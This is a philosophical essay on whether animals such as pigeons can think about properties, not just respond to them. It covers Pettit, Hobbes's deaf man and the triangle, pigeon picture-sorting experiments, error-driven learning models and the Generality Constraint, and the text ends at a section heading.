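# Responding to a Pattern and Thinking About It: Sensitisation, Signs and the Possession of Concepts

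## The difference between responding to a property and thinking about it

Many animals can learn to sort things by a shared feature, such as shape or colour. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an animal that does this also thinks about the feature, as a person does when reflecting on what triangles have in common. Psychologists have run relevant experiments since the 1970s. Much of the disagreement is about whether a creature needs words, or other signs that it shares with others, before it can think about a feature at all.

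In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following* (2023), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes a pigeon that gets food when it pecks at triangular doors. After a few of them, it also pecks at triangular doors it has never seen, in colours that are new to it. Pettit holds a functionalist view of belief, on which a belief is a state that represents how things are and, together with the creature's desires, steers it towards what it wants. By that standard, the pigeon believes of a given door that it is triangular (or, he adds, that it has some equivalent property), and so would a simple robot that pecked in the same way. But on his account the pigeon has no beliefs about triangularity. It responds to one door after another and never considers the shape as a topic in its own right.

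A *property*, or pattern, is what many different things have in common, such as being triangular. Each thing that has the property is an *instance* of it. *Sensitisation* is an inborn or trained disposition to respond in the same way to the instances of a property, including new ones, even if they differ in other ways. An *object of thought* is whatever an attitude, such as a belief or a wish, is about. The door is an object of thought for Pettit's pigeon. A property becomes an object of thought when a creature can attend to it, or believe something about it, apart from any instance.

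Thinking about a property doesn't in general require being able to define it. A schoolchild can say that a triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides, and the pigeon can't, but the lack of a definition can't in general be what the pigeon is missing. Pettit's discussion of the Fibonacci series (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) shows why. Each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it, or xₙ = xₙ₋₁ + xₙ₋₂. Anyone with the formula can continue the series, provided they already recognise sums, recognise two, and recognise what it is for one number to precede another. Definitions of those would draw on further patterns, and the defining has to stop somewhere. It stops at *basic* properties, which a thinker can recognise but cannot define in other terms. Pettit's examples include being a game and being red, and people think about games and redness all the time.

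Pettit, citing the philosopher Robert Cummins, distinguishes a representation *in* the pigeon from a representation *for* the pigeon. Training ensures the first, presumably a brain state that triangular doors trigger and that in turn triggers pecking. It does not ensure the second, which the pigeon could consult. A car offers a rough comparison. An automatic gearbox changes up at a certain speed, so something in it registers speed, and a mechanic will mention that component in explaining the gear changes. The speedometer also registers speed, but the driver can look at it and compare it with the limit. The comparison is imperfect because neither a pigeon nor a person has a driver inside who reads a dial. "Consult" must therefore refer to something the whole creature can do, which Pettit explains as paying attention to the property itself and forming beliefs or desires about it. He does not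 say what behaviour would reveal this ability, and most of the difficulty in judging real animals comes from that question.

### Two senses of "concept"

In a weak sense, a creature has the concept of a triangle if it can tell triangles from other things and act on the difference. In a strong sense, it has the concept only if it can think about triangularity itself. Pettit's pigeon has the concept only in the weak sense, so two people who agree about how the pigeon behaves can still disagree about whether it has the concept if they are using the word in different senses.

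In one experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs of trees, and other researchers widely cited this as proof that pigeons have concepts. Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, accepted that the birds could sort the photographs but rejected that conclusion. They compared the birds with a person taught to pick distributors out of a heap of car parts (in older petrol engines, a distributor sends current to each spark plug in turn). The person can do this by shape alone, without knowing what a distributor is. Allen and Hauser would say that this person recognises distributors but does not recognise anything *as* a distributor. Recognising an X requires only some way of telling Xs from other things, possibly by a feature that happens to go along with being an X. Recognising something *as* an X requires a representation that abstracts from how the thing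 looks. Once the person learns what distributors do, they can accept an odd-looking one and reject a dummy of the right shape.

They require more than the weak sense does but less than Pettit's strong sense, since someone could recognise part after part as a distributor and still have beliefs only about the parts. Many disputes over who has concepts are therefore about which sense of "concept" the parties mean, and there are more than two. Even when the parties agree on a sense, whether any animal has a concept in the strong sense remains a hard question.

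Whether a creature can think about a property in the strong sense also doesn't settle whether it is conscious, if that means that it feels anything. Pettit describes properties as objects of "awareness", which can be misread as a claim about feeling. In the abstracts of his Locke Lectures, *Minds that Speak* (2019), he claims that creatures who speak and reason have a richer kind of perceptual consciousness, in which perception is a field that they can explore and use in making judgements, while knowing that it may mislead them. He then asks whether this amounts to phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be in a state, and answers "Perhaps". He also counts creatures that cannot reason as conscious in a more modest sense. A pigeon might well feel hunger and have no thought about triangularity, and a system's ability to think about triangularity would not show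 that it feels anything.

### Whether thinking about a property takes public signs

A *public sign* is a word, gesture or token that several users share to communicate with one another. The question of whether a creature needs such signs to think about a property has three main answers.

On the strictest answer, nothing could *count* as thinking about a property without signs, just as nothing could count as checkmate without the rules of chess. People often place the American philosopher Donald Davidson near this end, as someone who denied that creatures without language think at all. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words*, reads him as a radical sceptic about whether such creatures think, which is a weaker position than a flat denial. Experiments can do little to test the strict answer directly. If an ape without signs behaved just as though it had a property in mind, a defender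 of the answer would redescribe the behaviour as very good sorting. The argument would then depend on how long that redescription stayed believable.

A milder answer is that creatures like us, as a matter of fact, could not have come to think about properties without signs, or would have done so late and badly. Pettit gives a cautious version of this answer. In the 2023 paper he argues that acting together would make properties salient to creatures like us and that signs would greatly help, and he leaves open that signs might even be a prerequisite. In the lecture abstracts he says that speech ensures certain mental abilities and is "perhaps not" necessary for the more purely psychological ones. Cathal O'Madagain (2026), in *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, a review of Pettit's 2024 book, compares the role of conversation in the book to that of a changed environment in natural selection.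 A cold climate explains why thick coats spread, although it does not produce them. Conversation likewise puts pressure on its participants to develop inner abilities, by mechanisms that the account can leave open.

The third answer is that thought comes first and signs only express it. Its best-known support is an argument from Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975), which O'Madagain summarises. To learn a word, a learner must connect it with what it stands for, so the learner must already be able to represent that thing and cannot have gained the ability from the word. O'Madagain thinks this argument counts against philosophers such as Andy Clark and José Luis Bermúdez, who hold that sentences are the vehicles in which we think about our own thoughts. O'Madagain also thinks it mostly doesn't affect Pettit's view, because the pressure Pettit describes is not a vehicle for thought.

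I̶n̶ any case the argument may prove less than it seems to.

A learner might need only sensitisation to attach a word to triangular things, and might then come to think about triangularity with the word's help. Pettit reads the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes in roughly this way. Nelson and Priselac, reviewing Pettit's book on Hobbes, *Made with Words*, point out that this reading avoids circularity only if the likeness that "subliminally" affects a wordless mind differs from the likeness that a word reveals.

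If that is right, the word has to do more than label, and one of Pettit's own examples shows that making a sound is not enough. He imagines a trainer who gets the pigeon to utter "troor" whenever it sees a triangular door. We can learn the door's shape from the sound, but nothing suggests that the pigeon uses it to mark that property, which it never attended to. Anyone who thinks that signs are necessary therefore has to explain what it takes to use a sound as a sign.

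A creature might need signs to *acquire* a concept but not to use it later, as a child may need a hand while learning to walk but not afterwards. Or it might need them every time it *uses* the concept, because the thinking consists in running words through the mind. Nelson and Priselac find Pettit's Hobbes unclear on this point, since thinking generally might just be thinking with words, or it might be a distinct ability that words make possible. A person who lost all language and could still think about triangularity would refute the claim about use but not the claim about acquisition. To refute the claim about acquisition, we would need a creature that could think about triangularity without ever having had signs.

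Public signs also differ from *private marks*, which one creature uses only to remind itself of something. A hermit who scratches a triangle on the wall of each cave where he found water is using a private mark. If private marks could make a property an object of thought, a creature might need signs to think about properties, but not other creatures to share them with.

### Five questions for every case

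The five questions below come from different authors, none of whom uses all five as the test of having a concept. Some philosophers would reject any such test. Quilty-Dunn defends a view that he calls Cartesian and links to Fodor. On this view, concepts are a certain sort of representation, and having them requires, in principle, no particular mental abilities. Someone who holds this view can still treat the answers as evidence about which mental representations a creature has, but a failure would never show that the creature lacked a concept.

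1. *Does the response extend to new instances?* Pettit's dog, which expects an outing at the word "Walk", does so across different voices and accents. A creature that failed here would have memorised a list. Success shows sensitisation, and so a concept in the weak sense, but it may leave open which property the creature has latched on to. Every closed straight-sided figure with three sides also has three corners, and pecking at triangles cannot tell us whether sides or corners matter to the bird.

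2. *Can the property guide behaviour when no instance is present?* Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug & play devices*, observes that most research on concepts concerns categorising, understandably, because experimenters need a stimulus for their participants to respond to. He thinks it just as important that we can use concepts to work out what to do, or what is the case, with nothing in front of us to prompt the thought. Quilty-Dunn rejects independence from the stimulus as a condition on concepts, and doubts that it is clear what dependence on a stimulus amounts to.

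3. *Can the creature combine the concept freely with its others?* Someone who can think that a door is triangular and that a cup is red should also be able to think that a cup is triangular, and some philosophers make this a condition on having concepts at all.

4. *Can the creature believe something of the property itself?* This is the strong sense put as a question. Pettit's examples come from joint action, as when a hunter believes that *this sort* of animal is the sort that the others want to catch. It is easy to credit a creature with too much here. We may be tempted to say that the pigeon believes triangular doors to be a good source of food, which sounds like a belief about a whole class. But an expectation of food at this door, and then at that one, would produce all the same pecking. A yes needs behaviour that no such run of single expectations would explain.

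5. *Can the creature treat its own sorting as possibly mistaken?* Pettit makes this part of following a rule, and thinks that we come to it through teaching and learning from one another. Allen, in *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), proposes to look for it in animals, as evidence that an animal monitors its own errors of discrimination. Researchers can collect such evidence without relying on language, and he argues that only an internal representation that we may reasonably call a concept could explain the ability. It takes more than learning from failure. A pigeon that pecks at the wrong door, gets nothing and pecks there less often has changed its habits, and it need never have doubted them.

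In an experiment that bears on this last question, O'Madagain and his colleagues gave three- and five-year-old children two successive pieces of evidence about where a marble was, and in some trials the second contradicted the first. The three-year-olds went by the latest evidence and did not check again. Children were significantly more likely to look for more evidence when a partner who had received conflicting evidence chose the other place. When their own evidence conflicted, great apes checked again significantly more often than the three-year-olds did, but they largely ignored a partner's contrary choice.

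O'Madagain concludes that there may be more than one route to this sort of caution, a social one that fits Pettit's account of human beings and a solitary one that needs no conversation. This counts against the idea that only creatures with language can doubt what they have taken to be true. But it only partly answers the fifth question, because the apes had reason to doubt where a reward was, and an animal could be cautious about that without ever wondering whether it had classified something correctly.

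## Pigeons that sort photographs

Pettit's pigeon is imaginary, but real pigeons have learned to sort by properties much harder to define than triangularity. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained five pigeons to peck when a photograph had a person in it. They drew on more than 1,200 colour slides and showed about 80 in a session, roughly half of them with at least one person. A hungry pigeon looked at a small screen through a transparent key. Pecking the key brought grain from time to time if the slide showed a person, and nothing if it didn't. The people varied in number, age, size and clothing, and other objects sometimes hid parts of them.

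Looking back on the experiment, Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) report that the birds learned quickly and also told apart pictures they had not seen before. In *Picture-object recognition in pigeons*, Delius, Emmerton and colleagues give smaller figures (80 slides, about 700 training trials, then 80 new slides) but agree about the result.

Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita (1995), in *Pigeons' discrimination of paintings by Monet and Picasso*, trained pigeons to sort paintings by style, which cannot be identified from any single object in a picture. Rozdzenski, in *Picasso, Monet And Pigeons* (2018), counts eight birds. Each saw ten paintings by Monet and ten by Picasso. Some birds got food for pecking at the Monets and others for pecking at the Picassos. Training continued until a bird reached a response ratio of 90 per cent (in effect, nine pecks in ten at the right painter) twice in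 a row, which took between 6 and 22 rounds.

The tests that followed are reported in Vokey and Tangen's *Learning an Artist's Style*, which describes a later simulation of the experiment. The birds still sorted the paintings correctly when the experimenters removed the colour from them or blurred them, so neither colour nor Picasso's sharper edges can have been their only guide. They did worse when the paintings were mirror-reversed, and worse still when they were upside down. They responded correctly to new paintings by both artists, and tended to treat Cézanne like Monet and Braque like Picasso.

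### What success on new pictures rules out

A pigeon that did well only on the training slides might have memorised them one by one. Pusch, Clark and colleagues (2022) report in *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* that when experimenters assign photographs to groups at random, so that nothing unites a group, pigeons can still learn which picture goes where, though far more slowly. But remembering old pictures can help a bird sort a new one only if the new picture shares something with them, even if that is only a close resemblance to one of them.

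The test doesn't show what the shared feature is. Delius and colleagues describe an experiment by Greene (1984) in which pigeons that seemed to be sorting photographs by whether they showed people in fact relied mostly on unidentified features of the background. To rule out background cues, Edwards and Honig (1987) used pairs of photographs with the same background, one with a person and one without, and their pigeons learned to go by the person. So pigeons can use a human figure as their cue, but we can't assume that they do so whenever the experimenter intends them to.

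Even a pigeon that sorts pictures by the figure in them may be using only parts of that figure. According to lecture notes from MIT, Cerella (1982) trained pigeons to pick out Charlie Brown from the other characters in the comic strip, and the birds then treated truncated, scrambled and upside-down Charlie Browns just like intact ones. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think pigeons probably handle complex pictures generally by reducing each category to a few visual features.

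Delius and colleagues take the strictest view, that the experiments show only that pigeons learned which pictures to peck for food. They doubt that a pigeon usually sees a photograph as standing for a scene, since engineers design photographs and screens to fool human eyes. They report in their review that pigeons and chickens can transfer some recognition between pictures and real objects, in both directions, but that this generally fails when the task requires finer distinctions.

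### What the birds learn

How simple could a successful method be? Vokey and Tangen built twenty simulated pigeons to find out, and trained them on one of Watanabe's sets of paintings. On each trial a simulated bird received a random square of 100 by 100 pixels cut from a painting, so it hardly ever had the same input twice. With three colour values for each pixel, the input was a list of 30,000 numbers, *x*. A standard piece of linear algebra (singular value decomposition) then picked out the patterns along which the training samples varied most. Vokey and Tangen call these patterns "macro-features". With the macro-features as the columns of a matrix *U*, a painting shrinks to a short list of numbers, *p* = *U*ᵀ*x*, which gives the amount of each macro-feature in it. A second stage gives each amount a weight and adds up the results:

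score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

A high score counts as one painter and a low score as the other. Training adjusts the weights after errors. With only the first eight or so macro-features, the model reproduced the pigeons' pattern of results, including their responses to new paintings. Simulated birds trained to favour Monet also favoured Cézanne and rejected Braque, and their response to Delacroix, who belongs to neither school, fell somewhere in between.

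A weighted sum is therefore enough for the task. Whether pigeons do anything similar is a separate matter, and there is some evidence that they do. Pusch and colleagues describe the *common elements model* of Soto and Wasserman, which pairs a simple layered network with learning from reward. Some features in a picture recur in many members of a category, and others belong to that picture alone. Each has a connection to the response, and the connection changes only when the reward differs from what the bird expected. The basic idea goes back to Rescorla and Wagner's theory of conditioning. For each feature *i* present on a trial,

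Δ*v*ᵢ = α(*r* − Σ*v*)

where *v*ᵢ is the strength of that feature's connection, Δ*v*ᵢ is the change in it, *r* is the reward, Σ*v* is the sum of the strengths of all the features present (and so the reward that the bird expects), and α sets the speed of learning.

A pigeon can come to respond to faces without being told that they matter. Suppose that a rewarded slide shows a face and a fence. At first both gain strength. The face continues to gain because it keeps appearing on rewarded slides. The fence also appears on slides without people, where the bird expects some grain and gets none, so *r* − Σ*v* is negative and the fence loses the strength it gained.

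The equation also predicts, less obviously, that pigeons will not learn the features shared by a category if they already know the right response to every picture, because without errors nothing drives learning. *Mechanisms of object recognition* describes Soto and Wasserman's tests of this prediction. Their pigeons first learned to give different responses to objects of the same category, which they could do only by using the peculiarities of each picture. The experimenters then dropped half of the trials, so that the remaining pictures fell into proper categories. A bird starting afresh on those pictures would learn the shared features, but these birds already knew the right responses and made no errors. As predicted, they generalised to new objects less well than birds without the earlier training.

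A more recent study, *Digital embryos*, used artificial objects "grown" by a computer and recorded where on them each pigeon pecked. Each bird used several features, but the features varied from bird to bird. The study concludes that a pigeon adds up separate features and does not seem to use their arrangement, in line with the error-driven account. In *Systematic Analysis of Pigeons' Discrimination of Pixelated Stimuli*, Delius and Delius (2019) also found differences between individuals, and suggested that artificial neural networks are the best model for what the birds do.

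All of this makes it harder to say which property a pigeon has learned. Two birds could sort the same slides equally well while responding to different things in them. The common elements model also fits Cerella's scrambled cartoons, because rearranging the elements doesn't change their sum. Pusch and colleagues add that in several experiments the model matched pigeons more closely than it matched people, so we shouldn't assume the result applies equally to us.

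### Why a functionalist still grants the bird beliefs

For a functionalist, even a creature that merely adds up features can have beliefs about the picture in front of it, because functionalism identifies a belief by what it does, not by how the brain produces it. Pettit takes his version from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Roughly, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. A hungry pigeon pecks at a slide with a person in it, which will get it grain if the slide is of the rewarded kind. If the bird has already been fed, it has less reason to peck, though it may register the same thing about the slide. On this account, being disposed to act this way is enough for the pigeon to believe that the slide is of the rewarded kind.

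Pettit's robot also meets this condition, because it has a goal and adjusts its pecking to how it represents each door. Vokey and Tangen's classifier would not meet it on its own, because it has no goal, but it could supply the beliefs of a robot that had one.

The functionalist claims only that "it believes the door is triangular" correctly explains why the robot pecked, not that the robot understands triangles or feels anything. That limited claim seems right. Some readers will still take the robot's case as a reason to reject functionalism. They may say that the word "belief" is no longer useful if so little is required to have one. Davidson, for other reasons, would deny that even the pigeon has beliefs.

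If belief requires this little, it is hard to say exactly what the bird believes. "There is a person in this picture" and "this picture has the features that tend to go with people" would lead to the same pecks on most slides. They would lead to different pecks on slides like Greene's, where the birds responded to the background, and there the first description looks wrong. Pettit's proviso about "some equivalent property" allows for this. A functionalist can be confident that the bird has a belief about the slide but quite unsure how to put it into words.

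### The Generality Constraint

Many philosophers would grant that the pigeon has the belief but deny that it has the concept of a person or a triangle. Their usual reason comes from Gareth Evans's *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Evans held that any thinker who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. He called this the *Generality Constraint*. For example, someone who can think that the kettle is hot and that the bath is full can also think that the kettle is full and that the bath is hot.

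The constraint exists because a thought has parts. Thinking that the kettle is hot uses two abilities, one for thinking of the kettle and another for thinking of things as hot, and each should be available for other thoughts. A creature with three abilities of the first sort and four of the second could think twelve thoughts. If a creature could think only that the kettle was hot, we would have no reason to divide its state into "kettle" and "hot".

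Suppose we train a pigeon to sort by shape on some trials and by colour on others, and it has seen a triangular door and a red cup. If we show it a triangular cup, it will probably respond to the shape. In that sense it can think of the cup as triangular. Real pigeons have done something comparable. Pusch and colleagues report work by Lazareva and others in which pigeons learned to sort photographs as cars, chairs, flowers or people, and in the same period learned to sort them as natural or artificial. So a pigeon can classify the same photograph in two ways.

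Evans's constraint concerns which thoughts a creature *can* have, but we have seen the pigeon respond to each combination only when an experimenter puts it on the screen. A person can think that a cup is triangular while looking at a round one, or at nothing, and can wonder whether it is. The pigeon may be able to have such thoughts too, but a simple test of combination is too easy, because anything with separate detectors for shape and colour would pass.

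### Concepts without language

It isn't obvious that most humans fully satisfy the constraint either, which helps the case for animal concepts. In a 2009 essay on invertebrate concepts, Peter Carruthers argues that Evans's constraint is too demanding. To have a concept, he thinks, a creature need only be able to combine it with *some* others. By that standard, insects may have concepts.

His best case is the honeybee. A forager that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and the angle and duration of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of the food. Other bees can follow the dance and fly there. Bees also dance about water, pollen and possible nest sites, so they can combine places and things in different ways. They dance about only a few kinds of things, but they do seem to combine them with places. This is better evidence of concepts than sorting pictures, which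 bees can also do. In *Honeybees can discriminate between Monet and Picasso paintings* (2013), they learned to tell the two painters' work apart, with some transfer to new paintings.

With his weaker constraint, Carruthers answers the charge that only a speaker could have thoughts with reusable parts, but the constraint leaves open how much reuse matters. Elisabeth Camp, in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), treats this as a matter of degree. A creature may be able to form few or many of the combinations its abilities allow, and a person with a full language is near the top of the range. On her account, a creature has conceptual thought if it can entertain *many* of these combinations *apart from* a direct encounter with what they represent. Language is an excellent way to meet both conditions, but she doesn't require it. An animal that works out, before acting, how to get something it can't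 see has to represent a state of affairs that doesn't exist yet.

I think the second half of Camp's condition is the important one for the pigeon.

Detecting one's own errors would be another kind of evidence. Allen's proposal, which grew out of his work with Hauser, is that we may reasonably credit an animal with a concept of X if it can systematically tell some Xs from some non-Xs, detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and use its ability to detect mistakes to get better at telling them apart. These conditions don't require language. Error-driven learning doesn't meet the second condition by itself, since the "error" in the equation above is only the difference between the grain that came and the grain the bird expected.

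### The pigeon and the five questions

The pigeon clearly extends its response to new instances, so it has a concept in the weak sense, even if we are unsure which one. It combines its classifications to a modest degree, which is enough to meet Carruthers's standard but not obviously enough to meet Evans's or Camp's. It has not plainly failed on any of the other three questions, mostly because the photograph experiments did not test them.

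Herrnstein and Loveland's pigeons always had a slide to respond to, so the results don't show whether a pigeon can use the property when no instance of it is present. In other experiments, a pigeon sees a sample, the sample disappears, and after a delay the bird has to pick its match. Pigeons can do this, so they retain something about what they have just seen. But remembering one picture for a few seconds demands much less than using the idea of a person to work out what to do.

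The closest evidence on whether a pigeon can believe something of the property itself concerns attention. The review *Categorization* describes an experiment by Smith and others with striped discs that varied in the width and tilt of the stripes. Only one of these dimensions mattered for eight of the pigeons, while both mattered for another eight. People usually find the one-dimensional task much easier, since they can attend to width, for example, and ignore tilt. The pigeons learned both tasks equally fast and well, which suggests that they didn't single out a dimension and attend to it, at least in that task. This doesn't show that they never can, and after long training pigeons have learned to match pictures by sameness, which is harder to explain by features alone.

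The photograph experiments also don't test whether a pigeon can treat its own sorting as mistaken. In *Memory without awareness* (2008), Sutton and Shettleworth let pigeons opt out of memory tests and found no good evidence that the birds knew when their memory was likely to fail. This is some evidence against self-monitoring in pigeons, but forgetting a sample is different from misclassifying a picture.

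An experimenter could test this more directly by giving the bird a key that cancels its choice before any grain arrives. If a pigeon cancelled its wrong choices more often than its right ones, on pictures it had never seen, that would be some initial evidence. The experimenter would still have to rule out the simpler explanation that the bird had learned to cancel whenever a picture had a middling score.

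## Hobbes's deaf man and the triangle

None of the pigeons had words, so their results can't show what difference a word would make. Thomas Hobbes took up that question in *Of Speech*, the fourth chapter of his *Leviathan* (1651). He imagines a man born deaf who has no use of speech. The man looks at a triangle beside two right angles, like the corners of a square, and works out that the triangle's three angles together equal the two right angles. If someone then shows him a triangle of a different shape, he can't know whether the same is true of it without "a new labour". A man with words who makes the same discovery concludes at once that it holds for every triangle.

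Both men are right about the first triangle, and there is a short proof. Call the two angles at the base α and β, and the angle at the top γ. Draw a line through the top corner, parallel to the base. Under that line, three angles now lie side by side at the corner. The middle one is γ, and the outer two equal α and β, because a straight line that crosses two parallels meets both at the same angle. The three together fill a straight line, so

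α + β + γ = 180°

Hobbes doesn't explain how his deaf man makes the comparison. The man might picture something like this, or cut off the corners and lay them next to each other. Either way, he works with one triangle. But the proof never uses the length of the base or the size of any angle, so it would work equally well for another triangle. The man therefore has everything he needs to draw the general conclusion, and Hobbes has to explain why he can't draw it.

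### The inference in steps

The speaker's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. In this figure, the three angles equal two right angles.
2. That follows only from its having straight sides and three angles, and from nothing else about it, such as the length of its sides.
3. Straight sides and three angles are all that I call a figure a "triangle" for.
4. So anything I call a triangle has the features that the result follows from.
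5. So every triangle has three angles equal to two right angles.

Hobbes grants the wordless man only step 1. The name first appears in step 3, where it connects a finding about one figure to a class of figures, most of which the speaker has never seen. The name also helps with memory, because once the speaker has the sentence in step 5, he can forget the original figure and doesn't need to repeat the comparison.

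Yet most of the generalising seems to happen in step 2, which doesn't mention the name. Anyone who understands that the result follows from straight sides and three angles alone already has a reason to expect it wherever those features recur. If the deaf man could take that step, the word "triangle" would save him effort, but he could think generally without it. Hobbes's argument therefore requires that the man can't take step 2.

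For Hobbes's example to work, the deaf man must lack the words "straight", "three" and "angle" as well as "triangle". If he lacked only "triangle", he could think "figure with straight sides and three angles" instead, and Hobbes counts a phrase like that as a single name.

Step 3 also requires the speaker to know which features are his reason for applying the word. This is easy with "triangle", which has a definition. But with a word for a basic property, such as "red", a speaker can apply it perfectly well and have no such features to list. Hobbes chose an example that suits his theory, and it is unclear how the inference would work for a word that its user can't define.

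The contrast between the two men also suggests a test that requires no words. We could let a creature discover something about one triangle and see whether it checks again on the next. Not checking again wouldn't be enough to pass, since pigeons also carry a response over from one triangle to another. The creature would also have to be selective about what it carries over, as the speaker is. If he had found that the first triangle's sides were all the same length, he would still measure the next one. A creature that could tell which findings carry over and which don't, without long training on each case, would be doing something like step 2.

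### What a mind without words contains

Hobbes thinks that a mind without words still has thoughts, which are images left behind by the senses. These images follow one another in trains, some of which wander while others are directed by a desire. As Tabb (2014) shows in *The Fate of Nebuchadnezzar*, Hobbes thought such trains allow animals and people alike to see one thing and conjecture what came before it or what will come next, as we expect rain from clouds. In his critique of the philosopher Thomas White, Hobbes describes comparison in three stages: the mind reviews an image of the past case, reviews an image of the present one, and produces a third image, of the difference between them. The weakness of this process is its reliance on memory, because old images fade.

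On this account, the deaf man can compare a triangle with two right angles, and perhaps one triangle with another. Hobbes thinks the man can't go further because every image is of a particular thing. Duncan (2012), in *Hobbes, Universal Names, and Nominalism*, explains that this position was unusual. Many philosophers of the time agreed that the world contains only particular things, with no "horse in general" besides the horses, but most of them allowed general *ideas* in the mind. Hobbes rejected those too, and held that only names are universal. The word "horse" is universal because it names each horse singly. Someone who hears the word "animal" may picture a cat on one occasion and a giraffe on another, but can't picture an animal of no particular kind.

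In the same way, any triangle the deaf man pictures has sides of a specific length. He has no image that leaves the length out, so he has no means of thinking step 2.

Duncan finds a gap in this argument. Hobbes seems to hold that an image represents a thing by resembling it. But a picture of a black cat resembles many black cats. A mental image presumably can too, and then it might serve as a general idea. Hobbes asserts in *De Corpore* (1655), his fullest account of language, that every idea is of one thing, but Duncan can't find how he would defend this. If Hobbes is wrong about it, the deaf man could let one triangle stand for the rest and ignore the length of its sides. He would need to control what he attended to, but it isn't obvious that this requires a word.

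### Marks, signs and truth

Hobbes gives names two uses. As *marks*, they help one person remember. He observes that some animals hide leftover food and then can't remember where they put it. A man who notices this weakness in himself sets up something visible to mark the spot, and names do the same for thoughts. Names also serve as *signs*, which tell other people what we think or want, as a bush hung outside a house once showed that wine was for sale there.

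Names also make truth possible, on his account. Duncan (2012), in *Hobbes on language*, reconstructs the theory. The basic sentence has the form "A is B", where A and B are both names, and

"A is B" is true if and only if B names everything that A names.

"Every triangle has angles equal to two right angles" is true because its predicate applies to everything that the word "triangle" applies to. Hobbes writes that without speech there is neither truth nor falsehood, although there can be error, as when someone expects a thing that never happens. So a triangle could surprise the deaf man, but he could not hold a false opinion about triangles in general.

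This supports Hobbes's case less than it may appear to. If only sentences can be true or false, then of course a man without sentences has no true general beliefs. But a critic can accept that use of "true" and still ask whether some other mental state might do the same job by preparing the man for triangles he hasn't seen.

Believing something about every triangle also differs from believing something about triangularity. The speaker in Hobbes's example does only the first. Hobbes accounts for the second with what he calls *abstract names*. We start with a word for a thing that is hot or moved, change it slightly, and get "heat" or "motion", which name what we were considering in the thing. "Triangularity" is a word of this kind. Hobbes warns that such a word separates the property only from our "account" of matter, not from matter itself. There is no heat apart from hot things, but we can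 now treat heat as one item in our reasoning and relate it to others. Treating a property this way comes closest to what Pettit says his pigeon can't do. Hobbes gives it only a few lines and doesn't explain how slightly changing a word could let someone think about a property they couldn't think about before.

### A private mark or a public sign

None of the five steps requires a second person. Hobbes describes the speaker as registering his discovery and sparing himself work later, which is what marks are for. He writes in *De Corpore* that names standing alone are marks, and that they are signs only as parts of speech. Duncan's *Hobbes, Signification, and Insignificant Names* quotes this passage in discussing how hard it is to determine what Hobbes thought names signify. On Hobbes's terms, then, a person who had always lived alone could in principle use private marks to draw the conclusion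 about all triangles.

One mark would not be enough, however. The hermit who scratches a triangle at each cave with water has a useful reminder, but he couldn't write the theorem with it. For that he would need a small language, even if he were its only user, with marks for sides, angles and equality, something that worked like "every", and a way of joining them.

He would also have to keep its meanings steady. In the first abuse of speech that Hobbes lists, people mislead themselves by recording their thoughts wrongly because their words shift in meaning. Suppose the hermit gradually came to use his triangle mark for three-cornered figures with bulging sides. His theorem would then be false, and he might not notice. Hobbes's remedy is to define words carefully before reasoning with them. A hermit could do that too, if the marks in his definitions didn't also change meaning. Pettit's own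 theory brings in other people at this point, but Hobbes's triangle example does not.

### Pettit's reading of Hobbes

In *Made with Words* (2008), Pettit credits Hobbes with the idea that language is an invention that transformed the human mind. As Tabb presents Pettit's reading, people before language had the same kind of mind as other animals, in which images came and went by association and nobody directed them. Words let people *classify*, because a general conception of a thing is a conception of it as the bearer of a general name. Words also let them think *actively*, by asking themselves questions and searching for the answers. People could now think explicitly about similarities that had previously affected them without their noticing.

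The triangle passage fits the claim about classifying fairly well, but it fits less well with the idea that a wordless mind is passive. Hobbes has the deaf man reach his result "by meditation". The man sets the figures side by side and compares them until he finds the answer, which seems to involve more than having images pass through his mind.

Tabb's main objection is that Pettit gives language the role that Hobbes gives curiosity. In *Leviathan*, human beings differ from other animals in wanting to know all the effects that a thing could have, whether or not these matter to them. Tabb thinks this curiosity comes before language and explains it. Curious people collect more knowledge than they can remember, which gives them a reason to want marks, and they can imagine what a mark would do before they make one. This is Tabb's answer to Pettit, who found it obscure how a desire to know causes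 could have led to words. The deaf man is a good example of such curiosity, though Tabb does not use him in the argument, because it is hard to see what practical use he would have for the sum of a triangle's angles.

But Tabb agrees with Pettit about step 5. On her reading, science needs names, and only people with names can form general propositions. Curiosity explains why anyone would want to form them. Tabb and Pettit therefore disagree mostly about what comes first and whether thought without words can be active, and much less about whether it can be general.

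*The Money of Fools*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Santa Barbara, goes further. It defends the view that Hobbes thought active, classifying thought was a natural power of any creature with sensation and imagination, including human beings without language and other animals. But it is then hard to explain why the deaf man has to start again with the second figure. If he can already class it with the first, he seems to lack only the knowledge that the result depends on what they share. One could reply that classing things together and tracing a result to its grounds are different abilities, and that Hobbes reserves only the second for speakers. That is a reasonable reading of the passage, but it still makes a large part of general thought depend on language.

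Abizadeh's *Hobbes on Mind* (2017) argues that Hobbes allows for reasoning without language but treats it as passive. On this reading, reasoning in language is active because the reasoner affirms propositions and reasons from them. This supports Pettit's link between words and activity but rejects the idea that reasoning itself begins with words.

In the most recent contribution, *Can animals reason?*, Yu (2026) says that Hobbes understood reasoning originally as a kind of computation with images. On this reading, Hobbes allowed that animals do some of it when they compare things they perceive, but denied that they reason with things they remember or imagine. This is hard to reconcile with Tabb's account, in which an animal predicts what will happen by comparing what it sees with what it remembers. Perhaps Yu and Tabb differ over what to call reasoning. On either view, Hobbes did not think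 words were necessary for comparing the angles of one figure with those of another in plain sight.

Pettit seems to be right that Hobbes makes the general conclusion depend on names, and his critics seem to be right that Hobbes allows for a good deal of directed thinking without them. Both points concern what Hobbes thought, so they leave open whether he was right.

### Whether the likeness must be noticed first

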